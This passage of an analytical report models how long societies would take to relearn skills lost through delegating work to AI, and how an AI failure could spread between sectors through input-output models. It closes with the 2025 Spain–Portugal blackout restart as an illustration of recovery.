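If α is 0.1 a year, people near full skill close about a tenth of the remaining gap each year. With this α, regaining half of full skill takes about 46 years when ε is 0.01 and about 14 years when ε is 0.25, the highest value that Park and colleagues consider. The table also gives times for a much slower learning rate, 0.013, which they estimated from school test scores.

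| ε | Years to half of full skill, α = 0.1 | Years to half of full skill, α = 0.013 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 174 |
| 0.01 | 46 | 352 |
| 0.001 | 69 | 531 |
| 0.0001 | 92 | 708 |
| 0 | Never | Never |

When ε is small, each tenfold reduction, such as from 0.01 to 0.001, adds about 23 years at the faster learning rate. Relearning time grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε because people learn faster once they have some skill to build on. With ε at 0.01 and α at 0.1, the first tenth of full skill takes 25 years, and the next four-tenths take only 21.

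Recovery is impossible only if ε is exactly zero and people have no skill left. In the equations, skill shrinks by a proportion of what remains, so it never reaches zero. In real life, skill can reach zero when the last practitioner dies, but ε would still be above zero if people had books, old equipment or the patience to experiment. Huang and Vishnoi's model has no term like ε, but skill still eventually returns to its full level from any starting point above zero if people stop delegating.

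Most societies would start relearning with some skill. If average skill were 0.159, as in the simulation without required practice, regaining half of full skill would take about 16 years with α at 0.1 and ε at 0.01. If people had done a fifth of their work without AI, they would start from 0.305 and take about 8 years. The 20 per cent rule looks more worthwhile when judged by recovery time, since it roughly halves the time a country would be short of skilled people.

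*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, likewise argues that people who lose a skill through disuse keep some knowledge of the task, and that the basic remedy is to let them practise again.

### Where the centuries come from

Park and colleagues give several recovery times that do not agree. They say that reaching half of full skill from zero would take approximately 2,000 time units with α at 0.05 and ε at 0.01, but the formula gives 92. Their figure equals 1/(αε), which is how long people would need to reach full skill if they never learned any faster than they did at the start. Elsewhere, the paper gives 77.8 time units for the same ε, which closely matches the formula if people start with 1 per cent of full skill.

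Park and colleagues also write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Their learning rate, α, of 0.013, apparently per year, does give a recovery time of centuries. They estimated it from 102 average mathematics scores in the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), a test of 15-year-olds, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They used the spread of the internet in each country as a stand-in for delegation. Their margin of error for α runs from 0.008 to 0.038, which gives a recovery time of 120 to 570 years when ε is 0.01.

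But the same scores gave a forgetting rate of only 0.004. At that rate, people who delegated everything for ten years would still have

e^(−0.004 × 10) ≈ 0.96,

or 96 per cent of the skill they started with, and would need more than 170 years to lose half. To lose nearly everything in a decade and then need centuries to recover, a society would have to forget as fast as the model's colonoscopy doctors and learn as slowly as its school systems.

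School scores are also a poor guide to how fast people learn. PISA tests a different group of 15-year-olds each time, so it measures changes in what pupils know by that age, not how quickly any of them learned it. In 2022, the average pupil in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had a skill of about 0.60 on the model's scale. That pupil had gone from knowing no mathematics at birth to more than half of full skill by age 15.

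Whole countries can also improve faster than the fitted rate allows. With α at 0.013, a country could gain at most about 8 PISA points in three years, even if its pupils delegated nothing. Cambodia gained 35 points in science between 2022 and 2025, according to the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026). That is more than four times the limit, although the model covers a different subject and a change in which pupils took the test could explain part of the gain.

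Park and colleagues acknowledge that test scores may have fallen for other reasons, such as the pandemic, new curricula and changes in the population. They reply that scores were falling before the pandemic and fell more steeply in countries where more people used the internet. This pattern is consistent with their model, but they do not claim it proves that technology caused the decline.

The newest results are also inconclusive. The OECD average in mathematics fell by another 9 points between 2022 and 2025, while science did not change, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. The fitted equation predicts a fall of less than 6 points in three years, even with complete delegation. Pupils may have started to lose skill faster once they had AI chatbots, but a general loss of skill would probably have lowered science scores too. According to Education International, a federation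 of teachers' unions, the PISA study also found that weaker reading was associated with longer screen time and less reading for pleasure, and that the relationship between AI tools and results depended on how pupils used them.

### Adding teachers to the model

The 15-year-olds learned quickly partly because they had teachers, but the model does not include teachers separately. Park and colleagues recommend keeping ε above about 0.10 by maintaining training programmes, written instructions and apprenticeships. The model could be extended by treating teachers from an intact sector as a larger ε, since they too let people with no skill begin to learn.

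On this interpretation, a country that still had such teachers might have an ε of 0.25 and regain half of a lost skill in 14 years, if α is 0.1. A country without them might have an ε of 0.01 and take 46 years. The difference of 32 years is most of a working life, so losing every intact sector would greatly slow recovery but not make it impossible.

The same approach gives a rough idea of what happens when many sectors need help at once. Suppose that ε is proportional to the number of teachers available, and that the teachers who could have given one sector an ε of 0.25 have to divide their time equally among ten sectors. Each sector then has an ε of 0.025 and takes about 36 years to regain half its skill. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the teachers could teach all ten trades.

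Good teachers would probably also raise α, because they help people who are already partly trained as well as complete beginners. Raising α would shorten recovery more than raising ε. With ε at 0.01 and α at 0.1, recovery takes 46 years. Doubling ε cuts that to 39 years, while doubling α cuts it to 23. A country planning for the loss of AI might therefore gain more from finding faster ways to train people than from keeping slightly more experts, as long as it kept some.

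## An input-output model of failure spreading between sectors

Faster training would help only if the trainees could work. An apprentice electrician needs cable, a working van and an employer who can pay her, and all of these depend on other industries. The skill model treats each kind of work separately, so it cannot show how a failure in one industry delays work in the others. Economists use input-output tables to study these links, and infrastructure engineers have adapted the method to model failures.

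### A table of who buys from whom

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. It uses tables, compiled by statistical offices, in which each industry has a row showing how much it sold to each of the others and a column showing how much it bought from them. The tables also cover final demand (mainly sales to households and governments), imports, and value added, which is mostly wages and profits (*Decision support system for distributed manufacturing based on input-output analysis*, 2022).

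Dividing an industry's purchases by its total output gives a kind of recipe. If car makers produce £100 million of cars and buy £20 million of steel, each pound's worth of cars takes 20p of steel. Let *A* be the table of recipes, *x* the output of each industry and *f* the final demand for it. Industries have to supply one another as well as the final buyers, so

*x* = *Ax* + *f*, which gives *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*f*.

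*I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The inverse adds up every round of orders. For example, if people buy more cars, car makers order more steel, steelworks order more coal, and the mines may order a few more cars.

The model fixes the mix of inputs each sector uses, so nobody in it replaces steel with aluminium or finds a cheaper supplier. This keeps the mathematics simple but makes the economy look more rigid than it is.

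### An AI failure in three sectors

Haimes and Jiang adapted Leontief's method to failures in 2001, according to *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022), and Haimes later developed it further with Joost Santos. Their model follows inoperability, *q*, the share of a sector's planned output that it cannot produce. A sector with a *q* of 0 is working normally, and one with a *q* of 1 has stopped. The equation is

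*q* = *A*∗*q* + *c*∗, which gives *q* = (*I* − *A*∗)⁻¹*c*∗.

Here *c*∗ is what each sector loses directly, and *A*∗ describes how much each sector loses when another fails. In this invented example, AI services, finance and logistics depend on one another as follows:

| Sector that loses output | If AI services stop | If finance stops | If logistics stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI services | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
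| Finance | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Logistics | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

Suppose that a fault stops half of AI services and does no direct damage elsewhere. Finance immediately loses 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of its output and logistics loses 0.15. Each then loses a little more because the other is in trouble, and AI services suffer too, perhaps because payments and spare parts arrive late. *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) gives a step-by-step form of the model, which makes this easy to follow:

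| Round | AI services | Finance | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct loss only | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.233 | 0.204 |
| Final result | 0.545 | 0.239 | 0.211 |

The sector with the highest inoperability need not lose the most money. If AI services normally produce £10 million a day, finance £50 million and logistics £40 million, their daily losses are about £5.5 million, £12 million and £8.5 million. The total is £26 million, although the original fault cost £5 million.

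A flaw that directly stopped half of each of the three sectors would do much more damage, raising inoperability to 0.67 in AI services, 0.86 in finance and 0.87 in logistics. But the formula is least reliable for near-total failures, which matter most to the argument about AI. With a direct loss of 0.95 in AI services alone, it gives that sector an inoperability of 1.04, which would mean losing more than its entire output. A modeller can cap the result at 1, but the formula would still be unreliable for failures this large.

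### Power cuts and cloud failures

Researchers have mostly used the model to study natural disasters, attacks and power cuts. *A Risk-based Input-Output Methodology for Measuring the Effects* (Anderson, Santos and Haimes, 2007) applies it to the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods for Natural Hazard-Induced Power Outage* (2025) uses it to estimate the wider economic losses when power companies can produce less electricity. It also cites a 2022 study by Bhattacharyya and Hastak that applied a similar method to the 2021 Texas blackouts.

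Studies like these usually calculate *A*∗ from official tables. They start with the recipes and rescale them by each sector's output:

*A*∗ = *x̂*⁻¹*Ax̂*,

where *x̂* is a matrix with the sectors' outputs along its diagonal. Each entry then equals the share of one sector's output that another sector normally buys. If logistics firms buy a tenth of all financial services, finance loses a tenth of its output when logistics stops. The calculation therefore follows lost orders from a failed customer back to its suppliers.

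A failure of AI would mostly harm the customers of AI companies. The amount customers pay for AI is a poor measure of that harm, because a bank might spend 1 per cent of its budget on AI and still be unable to open without it. The numbers in the three-sector example represent this kind of dependence, which surveys of AI use seldom measure.

A related danger is the failure of a major cloud region, a group of data centres run by Amazon or Microsoft. In 2026, the Cyber Monitoring Centre and the company Parametrix estimated that a 24-hour failure would cause direct losses of between £650 million and £1 billion in Britain, according to Okoone's *How UK's biggest companies became so dependent on the cloud*. The estimate leaves out the indirect losses that an input-output study would try to measure. CIR Magazine's *Cloud outage could cost UK firms £1bn, report warns* reports that the centre's chief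 executive expects the total to be significantly higher once it includes the effects on cloud users' own customers. Among larger companies, dependence on the cloud is highest in health, at 91 per cent, and is 76 per cent in both finance and transport. A single cloud failure could therefore hit several sectors directly, as in the example where all three lose half their output.

### What the equations leave out

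Dietzenbacher and Miller (2015), in *Reflections on the Inoperability Input-Output Model*, argue that the model is just a straightforward application of Leontief's. The algebra is short, and *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023) works through it. In Leontief's model, a fall in final demand of Δ*f* reduces output by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹Δ*f*.

Dividing each sector's lost output by its planned output gives *q*, the same inoperability that Haimes and Jiang's equation produces. Dietzenbacher and Miller still consider the application potentially very relevant and suggest two less standard input-output methods for studying disasters. Their criticism means the newer notation keeps all of the older model's limits, including its fixed recipes.

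Oosterhaven (2017) goes further in *On the limited usability of the inoperability IO model*, arguing that the model captures only some of a disaster's indirect effects, mainly harmful ones, and tends to overestimate those. It also misses most of the indirect benefits, such as the extra work for rival haulage firms when a flood closes one of them, and for builders afterwards. He concludes that governments should not use the model to decide which industries to help first.

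His point about benefits would be weaker in a general failure of AI, because rival firms cannot take over a competitor's customers if they have lost the same AI and have no one who can do the work without it. But it would fully apply if only one supplier failed, since many customers could switch to another.

Computable general equilibrium models, which economists also use to study disasters, do allow for substitution. Prices change, and firms and households replace what has become scarce. The three-sector example shows roughly how much this could matter. If finance and logistics could replace half of what they normally get from AI services, perhaps with older software and overtime, the entries 0.4 and 0.3 would fall to 0.2 and 0.15. Inoperability would then be 0.11 in finance and 0.10 in logistics, and the total daily loss would fall from £26 million to £15 million.

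Stocks delay the damage. A hospital with two weeks' supply of a drug can get through a three-day stoppage at the factory without running out, whereas the basic equation would count a loss on the first day. Most AI outages so far have lasted hours, so even small stocks and a little patience would prevent much of the harm. Once the stocks run out in a long failure, the basic equation becomes more accurate.

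Some newer models try to describe how an economy adjusts after a disaster. *An Agent-Based Extension to Sector-Wise Input-Output Recovery Models* (2025) cites one of them, Stéphane Hallegatte's 2008 adaptive regional model, which he applied to Hurricane Katrina. Such adjustments still need people who remember how to do the work.

### A recovery rate chosen in advance

The basic model gives the size of a failure but not how long it lasts. A dynamic version adds a recovery rate for each sector:

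d*q*/d*t* = *K*(*A*∗*q* + *c*∗ − *q*).

*K* is a matrix with the recovery rates along its diagonal. If the direct loss continues, inoperability settles at the level the basic model gives. If the loss ends, inoperability falls back towards zero, and it falls faster when the recovery rates are higher.

The modeller has to get the rates from somewhere. A common approach is to decide how long each sector should take to recover and work backwards. For a sector whose inoperability falls from *q*₀ to *q*ₜ in *T* days, ignoring its links to other sectors, the rate is

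*k* = ln(*q*₀/*q*ₜ)/*T*.

If experts expect finance to recover from 0.5 to 0.01 in 30 days, *k* is 0.13 a day. Putting that value into the equation then returns the experts' own forecast of 30 days. The model can show how delays in one sector slow another, but it can't be used to test whether the 30 days were realistic.

The equation relies on the assumption that repairs can begin even when none of the three sectors in the example is producing anything. Suppose all three have stopped completely, so that each *q* is 1, and the original fault then disappears. AI services would immediately start to recover at 80 per cent of their normal rate, and finance and logistics at 50 per cent.

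That is reasonable after a storm, because electricians, builders and spare parts can come from elsewhere, as they could after the bombing of Hamburg. The recovery rate *k* implicitly includes this outside help. If every sector had failed, a modeller could not simply reuse a rate from a disaster in which most of the country was still working.

### Repair by whatever still works

A small change to the model makes repair depend on the sectors that are still working. Nobody has fitted this illustrative extension to data, so the results below show only what follows from that assumption.

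Take the whole economy as one sector. With a constant rate of repair, *r*, inoperability falls according to

d*q*/d*t* = −*rq*.

If the working part of the economy does all the repairs, their speed also depends on its size, 1 − *q*:

d*q*/d*t* = −*r*(1 − *q*)*q*.

The table gives the time until inoperability falls to 0.1, in multiples of 1/*r*. If *r* is 0.1 a day, each unit is ten days.

| Inoperability at the start | Constant repair | Repair by the working part |
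|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 0.999 | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | Never |

In the model, assuming that the economy has to do its own repairs makes little difference to recovery time when half of it is still working. An economy that has lost 99 per cent of its output takes about three times as long to recover under this assumption, and one that has lost everything never recovers without outside help.

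To compare the failure of one sector with the failure of all under the same assumption, suppose there are three sectors of equal size, each failed sector starts at 0.99, and repair depends on the average working share of the three sectors. With *r* at 0.1 a day, a single failed sector takes about 27 days to reach 0.1. If two fail together, they take 33 days. If all three fail, they take 68 days, so most of the extra delay comes from losing the last intact sector.

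This is too favorable to the last sector, because it assumes that people in any trade can repair any other. Accountants at three intact firms could do little to repair a failed power station. The wartime shortage of machine tools suggested that which sector survives may matter more than how many do.

Outside help can also be added to the equation. If it is worth a fraction *h* of what the whole economy could do when healthy,

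d*q*/d*t* = −*r*(1 − *q* + *h*)*q*.

Starting from a complete stop, with *r* again at 0.1 a day, inoperability falls to 0.1 in 42 days if *h* is 0.1, 67 days if *h* is 0.01 and 91 days if *h* is 0.001. A hundredfold cut in help therefore only about doubles the delay. Even a little help speeds recovery a lot because the first people back at work can help repair the rest.

This is the same as the equation for relearning a skill without any delegation, with the working share of the economy in place of skill and *h* in place of ε. Lost skill and broken supply links could therefore slow recovery in similar ways, and an economy might have both problems after a general failure of AI. The match is not independent evidence, since both equations rest on the assumption that people recover faster when they have more to build on.

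### Restarting the Iberian grid

Power grids are a useful example of this kind of recovery, because most power stations need electricity to start. Their pumps, controls and cooling systems normally draw it from the grid. Only certain plants, often hydroelectric ones, can start without the grid by using their own batteries or small generators, which engineers call a black start. After a total blackout, operators have to restore the grid outwards from these plants or bring in power from another grid that is still running.

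On 28 April 2025 at 12:33, the mainland grids of Spain and Portugal lost all power. A rapid rise in voltage had made generators in Spain disconnect, which raised the voltage further and made more of them disconnect. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). A small area of France also lost power briefly, but the rest of Europe's grid had no significant disturbance, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up the expert panel that investigated.

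The main steps of the restart come from a chronology by ENTSO-E (2025). Times are Spanish.

| Time | Step | Source of power |
|---|---|---|
| 12:44 | First line from France back in use | France |
| 13:04 | Link from Morocco back in use | Morocco |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydro plants begin black starts | Spain's own plants |
| 13:35 | Eastern link from France back in use | France |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Two Portuguese plants complete black starts | Portugal's own plants |
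| 18:36 | First line from Spain to Portugal back in use | Spain |
| 21:35 | Southern line from Spain to Portugal back in use | Spain |
| 00:22 | Portuguese transmission grid complete | |
| About 04:00 | Spanish transmission grid complete | |

Spain began restoring power with outside help. The first substation to get power back was Hernani, near the French border, at 12:43, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator. In *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, a presentation of the panel's findings, Gouverneur (2025) describes Spain's black starts as a complement to the French and Moroccan links. The black starts were still a substantial part of the effort, and by 15:30 they had started eight separate areas of Spain. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that other attempts failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia,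 so operators had to bring power in from neighbouring areas.

Portugal had to begin alone because its only land neighbour was Spain. According to PAC World, it asked its two black-start plants, Castelo do Bode and Tapada do Outeiro, to start within about ten minutes of the blackout. Their first attempts failed, and Portugal had no working area until more than three and a half hours after the blackout. The Spanish line then sped up its recovery. Portugal still finished before Spain, probably in part because its grid was much smaller.

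Portugal's experience shows that a grid can restart without outside power, so Spain may not have needed France and Morocco either. It would still have had its own black-start areas, although restarting without the links might have taken much longer. The published figures do not break down the recovered power by source. The 5,508 megawatts that Red Eléctrica reported at 19:37 combined Spanish generation with imports from France, according to Enlit.

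That was about a fifth of demand, seven hours after the blackout. By 07:00 the next morning Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95 per cent. If repair had continued at the constant rate that gives one-fifth after seven hours, 56 per cent of demand would still have been without power at 07:00. The grid recovered slowly at first and then much faster, as it would if each working part helped to restart others. But operators had another reason to wait before reconnecting customers, because a small restarted area can collapse if demand and supply are badly matched. The pattern therefore supports the general idea but not the exact equation.

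The operators in Spain and Portugal still had the skills needed for the restart. They had plans, knew their own grids and could call colleagues abroad who were working normally. A country whose operators had left such work to AI for decades could still have received electricity from France, but its staff might not have known which lines to connect first or how to keep a small restarted area stable. If the telephones were working, French engineers could perhaps have told them what to do.

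During the restart, the grid operators could still talk to one another, but voice communications failed at local distribution companies and power plants. Operators also struggled to start some black-start units. Solar and wind generators that they could not control, or in some cases even monitor, made it harder to keep the restarted areas stable.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) summarises the panel's final report, which recommends ways to restore power as well as prevent blackouts. According to Power Magazine, the panel's report calls for realistic black-start tests at least every three years, joint training at least as often for grid operators, distribution companies and major grid users, and 24 hours of communications that do not depend on public networks. These precautions are for people who already know the work and plants that were already supposed to start without power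 from the grid. A reserve of people able to work without AI would probably need testing too, and more often than every three years if their skills faded quickly.
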